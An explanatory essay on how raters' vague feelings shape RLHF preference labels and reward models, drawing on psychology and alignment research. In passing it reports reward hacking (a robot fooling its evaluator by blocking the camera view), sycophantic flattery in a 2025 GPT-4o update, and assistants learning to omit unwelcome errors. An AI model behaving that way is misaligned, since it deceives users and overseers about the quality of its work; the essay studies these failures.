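# Vague emotional feedback from raters and what AI models learn from it

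## What raters record and how it trains a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their first and largest round of training, mostly on text from the internet, teaches them to continue a document but not to answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train them further, partly on the opinions of raters, who may be paid or volunteers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that use many thousands of these choices to change the model's behaviour.

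The approach is appealing because people can often recognise good work they could not specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), joint work with the AI company DeepMind, gives an early demonstration. An evaluator watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and each time chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, the figure could do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, which produced a less elegant flip. The same project also revealed a weakness in the approach. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

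Developers still use human picks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference training alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Such preferences are often hard to put into words too, and a comparison task does not require raters to explain them.

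### A feeling without a stated cause

Suppose a nervous user asks an assistant for an opinion on a business plan that contains a cost error. Answer A reassures the user but doesn't mention the error, while answer B points it out plainly. A rater picks A because it "feels supportive".

The answers differ in register and substance. Register is an answer's tone, formality, warmth, confidence and formatting. Substance is its correctness, relevance, completeness and soundness as advice. A has the warmer register, and B has the better substance, at least on the point that matters most to someone about to spend money.

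"Feels supportive" is vague affective feedback, a rater's description of how an answer feels (warm, cold, off) that doesn't identify which property of the answer caused the feeling. It is easy to confuse with feedback about tone. A rater who writes "B is too curt" has named a specific feature of the tone, and a developer can decide whether to act on it. Tone can also influence feedback that doesn't mention it. A rater might sincerely write that A is "more helpful" but have chosen it for its warmth. Sometimes nobody knows the cause. If a rater writes that B "feels off", they may have reacted to cold wording, or half-noticed a real flaw in the advice that they couldn't put into words.

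We don't know why the rater chose A, even though "supportive" sounds like a remark about tone. The rater may have preferred its warmth, or A may also have laid out the next steps more clearly, which the rater found supportive in a practical sense. Ordinary evaluation words often have this range of meanings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so people who appear to disagree about an answer may be measuring different things.

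A rater's impression of a model can reflect its accuracy as well as its manners. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", the habit of judging a model by trying it on one's own tasks. Of these respondents, 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its test scores suggested. By their own account, they mostly judged whether a model got things right: 92% chose correctness as a criterion for judging outputs, compared with 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their own way of working. However, they were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, and people don't always know what drives their judgments.

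Preferring warmth is not a defect in itself, either. Lambert describes someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and then gives much the same advice. A rater who prefers the kinder reply gives up little or no substance, and the person may take in the advice better. The business plan is a harder case because the warm answer is also the flawed one.

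### From a choice to a trained assistant

Developers usually first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests at all. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. This choice is recorded as a preference label, which marks the answer the rater preferred for that prompt. Comparisons are the usual kind of feedback, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques as other kinds.

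Raters cannot judge every answer that the assistant produces during training, so developers build a stand-in for them. The reward model is typically a language model with an altered final layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, a score. To fit the scores to the labels, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

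$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

In the business plan example, the reward model might at first give A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.4 (the numbers are invented), perhaps because other raters, on other pairs, preferred answers that caught mistakes. The difference is −1, so the formula gives a 27% chance that a rater picks A. The label records that the rater did pick A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, here 1.31, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce that penalty. If the scores end up at 1.2 for A and 0.2 for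 B, the predicted chance of picking A rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

The adjustment also affects the scores of other answers, because the same parameters produce every score. Answers that resemble A therefore tend to score higher too, but the label doesn't determine which similarities count.

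In the last stage the assistant itself changes. Researchers call the model under training the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this would chase the score into strange territory, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart). In the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, the quantity to maximise for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, with λ for the size of the charge,

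$$r(x,y) - \lambda \left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π gives the policy's probability of writing the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model's. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start costs λ × 2.3. With λ at 0.1 that is 0.23 points, a small price if A-like answers score a full point higher than B-like ones. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation, under which a slight tilt in the labels can grow into a marked habit of the assistant.

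One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the preference labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it from the same formulas. In another variant, training on AI feedback, a second language model picks the better answer instead of a human rater. This costs less than a cent per judgment, while Lambert puts the cost of a human judgment at a dollar or more.

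None of these steps involves checking the business plan's costs. The error can lower A's score only if it affected someone's choice on this pair or a similar one.

### How little a label carries

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. Some projects ask raters for more detail. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. Raters in that work could also add notes. But to train the reward model, the developers reduced the eight points to a choice of one answer over the other. A rater who chose A after agonising over the business plan leaves the same record as one who chose A at a glance. Developers learn even less from a user's click on a thumbs-up button, because there is no second answer to compare. Such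 clicks played a part in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users.

The label is also relative. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. If B had contained a worse mistake than A's, choosing A would have been sound, and the label would have been the same.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and may carry much less. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes a label's entropy, or how unpredictable it is, from the information it holds about what the rater would want on reflection. A rater who skims both answers and picks at random produces labels with a full bit of entropy but no information about what they would want. Some real ratings look similarly random. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange more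 than once. One rater gave a greeting ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, and they grant that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But the better answer may be less clear when one soothes and the other corrects.

Adding raters averages out random slips, but there is a limit to what developers can learn from anonymous choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) identifies that limit. Suppose 70% of raters choose A. Perhaps 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Perhaps every rater wavers and would pick A seven times in ten. Or perhaps only 40% prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference but split evenly because the task forces an answer, which adds 30 points to A's share. All three situations produce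 the same data, from which developers can learn only the average lean towards A. To tell the situations apart, they would have to show the same pair to the same rater twice and let raters decline to choose.

This is a mathematical result, which Saravanan and colleagues checked on artificial data. It makes the generous assumption that raters with no preference choose at random, with equal odds for each answer. They note that if these forced choices favor one side, the record is even harder to interpret. This would happen if raters who couldn't judge the costs in a business plan settled for the friendlier answer. It would take experiments to find out how often raters do this.

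We could know exactly how many raters preferred A, and how firmly, without knowing why. A hundred raters who chose A for its warmth would produce the same labels as a hundred who chose it for its clear next steps.

### Which property does the model learn to produce?

Since the first experiments on text, reward models have had to infer why raters preferred one output to another, and the results have surprised the models' developers. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), raters made 60,000 comparisons, each time choosing the best of four summaries. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. After training, the model mostly copied sentences from the news articles it summarised, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries were new, compared with 91.7% before. The summaries also became far more accurate. The researchers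 judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before this training.

OpenAI thought the model copied partly because raters rewarded accuracy and copying was the easiest way to achieve it. But the raters also preferred a copy of an article's first three sentences to summaries by human writers, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the point. A rater in a hurry can approve copied text quickly. The labels are equally consistent with raters wanting accuracy and with raters wanting text that was easy to check, and in either case they trained the model to copy. In OpenAI's later project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, though some may have wanted coverage rather than length, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed.

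Copying and length are easy to count once someone thinks to look, but what makes an answer "feel supportive" is harder to measure. Answer A is warm and encouraging, contains no criticism, and leaves out the cost error. A reward model can fit the label by raising the score of any of these features, or some mixture of them. Suppose an answer C is as warm as A but also points out the error, as B does. Many people would want the assistant to write C, but the label for A over B doesn't determine where C should rank. C will do well if the reward model has attached the higher score to warmth, but if it has attached it to the absence of bad news, C will lose to A and the assistant will learn not to point out cost errors.

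## How a feeling becomes a preference label

Developers can ask raters to explain their choices, and the explanations may be of some use. But about fifty years of psychological research suggests that people often explain their own choices inaccurately. Psychologists have also studied the earlier step, in which a feeling becomes a judgment of quality.

### Feelings as evidence

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that life seems better on some days than on others because people judge it by their current mood. Another theory held that a good mood brings happy memories to mind. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), they asked 61 undergraduates to describe a recent happy or sad event, which put the students in a matching mood, and then to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole. The students did this in an odd little room. The researchers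 told some of them that the room might make them feel elated, and others that it might make them feel depressed.

Students who had just written about something sad rated their lives about as highly as a comparison group, whose mood the researchers had left alone, if they could blame the room for their sadness. Those who expected the room to cheer them up gave especially low ratings. The memories were equally fresh in both sad groups, but the groups differed in whether they took the feeling as evidence about their lives. In a second experiment, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but rain did not lower the ratings if the interviewer first asked about the weather.

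Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, builds a general account on these results. People treat their feelings as information, and they assume a feeling is about whatever they are attending to unless something points them to another cause. They are often right. A rater's feeling is valid evidence of how they respond to an answer if the answer produced it, but it is misleading if it came from a bad night's sleep or the previous task, and the rater may not notice the difference.

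A rater who feels reassured while reading response A will tend to credit A, though the feeling doesn't show which part of the response was reassuring. Schwarz points out that researchers have the same difficulty. A feeling caused by an object always occurs together with the properties that caused it, so their influences are hard to separate. Experimenters therefore use sources of feeling unrelated to the object, such as strange rooms and the weather.

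*A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, a post on the blog Replication Index, examines a later chapter that Schwarz co-wrote on how people judge their lives and calls the support for its claims weak and biased. The 1983 samples were small, and attributing the mood to an outside cause removed its effect only for bad moods. Schwarz cites several later experiments with the same pattern. None of this work involved comparing two AI answers, so it supports a mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism decides a label.

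According to Schwarz, people rely more on their feelings when they are short of time, have little attention or motivation, or know little about the subject. They also rely on feelings more when judging how enjoyable something will be than when judging how useful it will be. A crowd worker who assesses a business plan without knowing any accounting meets at least one of these conditions and probably more.

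The same feeling can lead to opposite choices if the question changes. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, happy and sad people listed bird names. When the researchers asked whether they were satisfied with what they had done, the happy people decided they were and stopped, while the sad people carried on. When the researchers asked whether they were enjoying themselves, the happy people carried on and the sad people stopped. A rater looking for the answer they like and a rater looking for the more useful one might draw different conclusions from the same warm feeling about answer A.

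People also treat the feeling that a text is easy to read as evidence that it is true. In one experiment, readers were more likely to believe a statement such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when its colour stood out from the background, though few of them would have given the colour as a reason. A neatly laid-out answer may gain some credibility in the same way, although the experiment used single sentences.

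A related error is the halo effect, in which one liked trait, or a good overall impression, raises a person's opinion of unrelated traits. A rater who finds A warm may then judge its costings sound. This rater believes A is more accurate, so they haven't chosen warmth over accuracy. Mood may affect how strong the effect is. Schwarz reports that people in a sad mood showed smaller halo effects when forming impressions of others, and that they weighed the strength of an argument more carefully than happy people did. If that carries over to rating work, raters may check an answer less carefully when it cheers them up.

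### What raters can say about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that people asked for a reason give one that seems plausible, based on a theory about what usually causes such a judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, retells their best-known demonstration, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. The shoppers explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

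People can even fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to, and shifted towards the position they had defended. The researchers then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, when they had filled in the same questionnaire. The students said they had held their new opinion all along.

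The same two psychologists also tested the halo effect that year. Students watched a filmed interview with an instructor who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version found the instructor's looks, mannerisms and accent more irritating. They believed these features had lowered their opinion of the instructor, when in fact their dislike of the instructor had made the features irritating. A rater who dislikes B's brisk tone might similarly report that they marked B down because its advice was thin.

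Nisbett and Wilson expected people's stated reasons to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and plausibly affects such judgments. A rater who calls B "too curt" may well be right about why they disliked it, because curtness is noticeable and people know that it puts them off. Raters are less likely to name the order of the answers or their own tiredness as a cause.

Their argument remains disputed. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 claim that verbal reports are a rich source of data on how people think. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues noted that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was running a research programme that continued it. One difficulty is that experimenters rarely know the true reason for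 a choice, so they can't check the reported one. To get around this, Johansson and Hall's group had asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them why they had chosen the face now in front of them. The reasons people gave for preferring that face could not have caused their choice, because they had rejected that face. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

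### Defending a choice they didn't make

Wu applied the swap to preference labels. The 50 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid study participants, did what looked like an ordinary rating job. Each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public collection released by Anthropic and picked the better answer in each pair. After ten of the choices, a new page asked them to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the answer they had picked, but four showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The other answer was no longer on the screen.

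In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant's explanation did not mention that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants did not mention a problem in any of their four swaps. The explanations were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write.

Wu sorted the 182 explanations into three groups by which answer they described. In 42 cases, participants described the answer on the screen, which they had rejected, and so justified a choice they had never made. One participant had picked a reasonable account of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information". In 69 cases, the explanation matched the answer that the participant had picked. For example, one participant praised details about Columbus's plans that appeared in the original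 choice but not on the screen. The remaining 71 explanations, typically comments like "Good response. I like it", would have fitted either answer.

That last group, the largest of the three, is almost purely vague emotional feedback. But Wu sorted only the explanations of swapped choices, so we can't tell whether the swap made people vaguer or they are just as vague about choices they did make.

The experiment casts more doubt on using comments to recover the reasons behind labels than on the labels themselves. A developer who collected the 42 mistaken explanations would have fluent, specific reasons for preferences that nobody had expressed. The 91% figure does not measure the share of bad labels, because in ordinary rating work the computer records the choice when the rater makes it and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice even count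 somewhat in the raters' favour, since these participants had evidently read the answer they picked and remembered something about it.

Some participants probably noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, and paid workers may hesitate to point out a website's mistake. Wu replies that silent raters leave the same record whether or not they noticed.

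The sample was a small group of crowd workers, and Wu grants that professional raters might behave differently. Professional rating software often keeps both answers in view, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Language models did most of the sorting, and it is sometimes hard to judge which answer a short comment refers to.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in the collection only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Part of that disagreement may come from raters who had no preference but were forced to choose. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that looked almost random.

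Non-attitudes differ from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A person deciding between A and B might think first of how nervous the user is and choose A, and on another day think first of the money and choose B. Both considerations are reasonable, so the choice carries some information about what this person cares about, even if the choice could change from day to day.

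To find out which kind of answer they are dealing with, developers can check whether a rater stays consistent when nothing relevant has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- show the rater the same item again later;
- reword the item without changing its meaning;
- reverse the order of the two answers;
- compare the rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

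Large swings in ratings on trivial content suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a preference constructed on the spot. None of the four checks detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that rater's labels are consistent. They reliably measure comfort, although the developer wanted to measure usefulness.

The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked with various AI models and scored the replies. There they found the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. In all, 44 pairs of scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including a correct answer about burying a geocache that the same person scored 89 and 15. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that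 declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader can take as either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only cases selected for being inconsistent, and the researchers had to judge whether an exchange gave anyone a basis for a preference.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Its raters scored how harmful requests to an AI would be, and some of the requests were near-paraphrases. The same rater was usually fairly consistent, scoring two requests with the same meaning within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but the scores were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the worst case, a rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a near-paraphrase at 0.

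Ghafouri and colleagues also asked what happens to the majority verdict if the inconsistent raters are left out. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means the rater scored requests on one theme no more alike than requests picked at random. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Less consistent raters were thus also more lenient, so their inconsistency did not cancel out as random error would. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-not classification for 18.6% of the requests.

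It is less clear how much that figure matters. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the classification changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half, so some classifications evidently change whenever the panel changes. The measure can also penalise good judgment, because a single theme may include mild and severe requests, and a rater who tells them apart will have a high variance within it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing high-variance raters would produce a better reward model. The raters also judged the harmfulness of single requests rather than choosing between two answers.

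### How raters read, and what changes when they listen

A rater can only respond to the parts of an answer that they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recorded the mouse's path. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness.

Raters often decided before they had finished reading. The words they skipped were concentrated near the ends of the answers. They skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, even though the chosen answers were slightly longer. In the business plan example, a rater who already liked A by the second paragraph might not reach the end of B and so miss a correction there.

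Raters reread something in about half of the trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. The researchers interpret this as a final check by people who had already made up their minds. But the extra reading may also have helped create the preference, and it's impossible to tell from mouse movements which came first.

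Raters who agreed with each other had reread more often than raters who disagreed, so rereading was not a sign of confusion. Raters who disagreed switched between the two answers more often, which fits with indecision. The proportion of blurred words that raters uncovered made no difference to agreement, so skimming may do little harm when one answer is plainly worse. The blurring slowed raters down, and some complained about it, so they may read differently in normal rating work.

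After each choice, the raters picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or "other". A rater who chose A because it was kind would have had to pick "more helpful" or "other".

Raters' judgments seem to depend partly on whether they read an answer or hear it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of answers from PRISM. About nine people read each pair, and about nine others heard it in a computer-generated voice. The two groups favoured the same answer in 53 pairs, hardly better than chance.

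Agreement was higher for pairs in which one answer clearly outscored the other, so close calls account for part of this result. Nine people is also a small panel, and two panels of readers would have disagreed on some pairs too. But the switch from reading to listening changed judgments in ways that close calls don't explain. Longer answers got higher scores in both groups, and the advantage was about 40% larger among readers, who can see at a glance how much text there is. Readers justified their choices with words like "detail", while listeners more often wrote about the "user" and "help". The winner also changed for 68% of the exchanges that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the rest.

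Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listening encourages people to ask whether an answer serves the person, whereas reading encourages them to examine its content. If so, raters would be more likely to choose A when they hear it. But this explanation is based on word counts from the raters' comments, and Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies to those comments too. The answers were also written to be read and then converted to speech, and a more expressive voice removed some of the differences between listeners and readers.

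### Do strained raters want more comfort?

In the 1983 experiments, the feelings came from a room or the weather. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that they can also come from the job. They hypothesise that raters who work under prolonged stress come to favour answers that acknowledge a person's feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the person's mood, and wait before giving advice. They base this partly on the idea that people use feelings as information, and partly on attachment theory, according to which distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

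The strain of working with distressing material could reach preference labels in two ways. Workers may spend some of their time screening violent or abusive material and carry the effects into preference work. Preference work can also be distressing itself when the conversations concern abuse or suicide. If raters share an employer and a workload, their judgments may shift in the same direction, and a shared shift does not average out as the effects of individual moods might.

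**There is no direct evidence for the hypothesis yet.** Journalists and researchers have documented harsh conditions mainly among content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say plainly that they cannot show that preference raters went through such a change, or that it affected any particular model. They offer five predictions instead:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate unconditionally.
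2. Affected models respond in this way most strongly to people who write about trauma or loneliness, and least to people with neutral factual questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional topics and resemble each other on neutral ones.
4. When a user is in distress, affected models give more space to validation, relative to coping advice and referrals, than models trained under ordinary conditions.
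5. When a message falls between a case for refusal and a case for support, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively and are less likely to issue a stock refusal.

The first prediction is the most informative, but outsiders can't test it because only the companies hold records of individual raters over time. The others concern how finished models behave, which has many possible causes. For example, a company may have deliberately trained its assistant to be more comforting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their predictions with a rival account in which training makes a model warmer by a similar amount on every topic. That account is weak, because even perfectly relaxed raters would presumably want more comfort in a reply to a grieving person than in a reply about tax forms.

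Psychological research doesn't clearly support their prediction either. Tired and overloaded people rely more on their feelings, according to Schwarz. But in the experiments on mood, sad people examined arguments more closely than happy people did, and feelings lost their influence once people knew what had caused them. A rater who has just read an account of abuse knows why they feel bad. In one study, just naming the emotion stopped it from affecting unrelated judgments. Months of strain may affect judgment differently from a brief low mood in a laboratory, but we can't tell from these experiments.

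Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study to check whether their measures of validation and redirection are reliable, using 200 prompts and three successive versions of one openly available model. The pilot would not test whether strain causes anything. To test that, they suggest comparing the choices raters make under neutral and stressful conditions. This experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

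## What instructions leave open and where raters disagree

Developers can't control a rater's mood, but they write the rater's instructions. For the business plan, they could tell raters to prefer an answer that catches a cost error over one that misses it, however kind the second one is. Some published guidelines come close to this. Others deliberately leave a lot to rater discretion, meaning the rater's own judgment where the instructions don't settle the choice.

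### What guidelines ask for

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compared the wording that developers had used in instructions to raters up to then. One of the stricter examples is from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions. Its raters got a video and detailed instructions, intended "to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible", with criteria in order of priority. The criteria included "whether or not the answer contains unsupported information" and how much irrelevant information it contained.

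When Anthropic collected its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness, it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what those terms meant. "Our goal is not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", its researchers wrote. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the company's reasoning, Anthropic hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as good a return on cost as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

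Many guidelines mix the two approaches. DeepMind told raters for GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with quotations, that "helpful answers are better" and that "answers which make you read less are better". Google gave the raters of its chatbot LaMDA detailed definitions of safety and quality, but also told them to use their common sense. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI chose raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. This also sets a standard, but outsiders can't read the parts the researchers never wrote down.

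*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more recent datasets whose raters answered broad questions. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. For MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, they said which of two answers they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better.

Most of this wording is about content or length. It offers little guidance on how warm an answer should be, so a rater could pick either A or B as the more "helpful" reply to a nervous user.

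Kirk and colleagues point out, though, that a vague question can pick up important qualities the developers hadn't thought to list. That is a good argument for asking one, but raters may fall back on shortcuts such as judging a response by its length.

### Setting a standard or inviting an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argued that dataset builders should choose between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply one standard whether or not they agree with it. A company that must enforce its own content policy needs labels of this kind. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own opinions, which suits a researcher studying how opinions vary. Developers who choose neither get data that doesn't apply any standard consistently or survey opinion properly.

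The choice also determines how to read a disagreement. Under prescriptive instructions, a disagreement means a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive instructions, it may be what the researcher wanted to find, although raters who give their opinions also make mistakes.

Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group received detailed guidelines and was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group was asked the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

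The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. People who gave their personal opinion agreed 73.9% of the time, but the published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 67%, so κ was only 0.20. With the detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and κ to 0.78. Raters given the short definition did no better than the opinion group, agreeing 72.5% of the time, for a κ of 0.15.

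So asking people to apply a standard made no difference until the researchers spelled it out. If the same holds for AI answers, raters told to reward helpfulness, with only a one-line definition, will mostly apply their own idea of it. But judging whether a post is hateful is simpler than comparing two long answers, and nobody knows whether guidelines of any length could bring κ to 0.78 on a question like "which reply is more supportive?"

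High agreement also doesn't show that the standard is good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts an example from television research. A team at UCLA wrote rules for classifying violence in programmes and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, raters told to always prefer the warmer answer might agree closely and still produce a bad assistant.

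Outsiders can at least read a written standard and object to it. But they usually can't tell from the labels whether raters followed it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't normally record which guideline they relied on for each item. Even if there were a guideline about accuracy, the label for A over B wouldn't show whether the rater had applied, misread or forgotten it.

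### When principles conflict or don't apply

Some developers write down general principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". Buyl and colleagues worked out when such a list leaves the choice to the rater. They take one principle at a time and ask which of two answers follows it better. The result is 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second, or 0 if the principle doesn't favour either. This gives three possible cases:

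- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
- **Indifference:** every principle gives 0.

A list of principles leaves raters room for discretion whenever the principles conflict. Suppose the list consists of "be accurate" and "reassure anxious users". Answer B is more accurate and answer A is more reassuring, so the rater has to decide which principle matters more. Answer C is as warm as A but also points out the cost error, so the list favors C over A. A list of principles could therefore teach an assistant to prefer C to A, but not which of A and B to prefer unless it also ranks the principles.

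To find out how often each case occurs, Buyl and colleagues examined two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. They took the 21 "seed" principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that drew up principles with public input, and had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers on each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

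Raters chose against the consensus in 28.9% of the consensus cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking data, not counting ties. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which is a harsh name because the raters had never seen these 21 principles, and GPT-4o, which decided what each principle favoured, may have been wrong. The bar for consensus is also low, since it is enough that one principle favours an answer if the other 20 favour neither. A rater who went against that single principle because the other answer was clearer or kinder may have had a good reason.

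Reward models trained on these labels went against the consensus nearly as often as the raters did, in 21–23% of cases in Anthropic's data and 13–18% in the Peking data. They may have learned a consistent preference that the 21 principles don't capture, or they may make mistakes about as often as people do. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because its own judgments defined the consensus.

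Cases of conflict reveal which principles raters put first. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight $w$, chosen so that the formula

$$P(\text{rater sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

fits the choices as well as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles competing instead of answers. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty came near the top, and "be helpful" and "be obedient" near the bottom. That makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle won every time.

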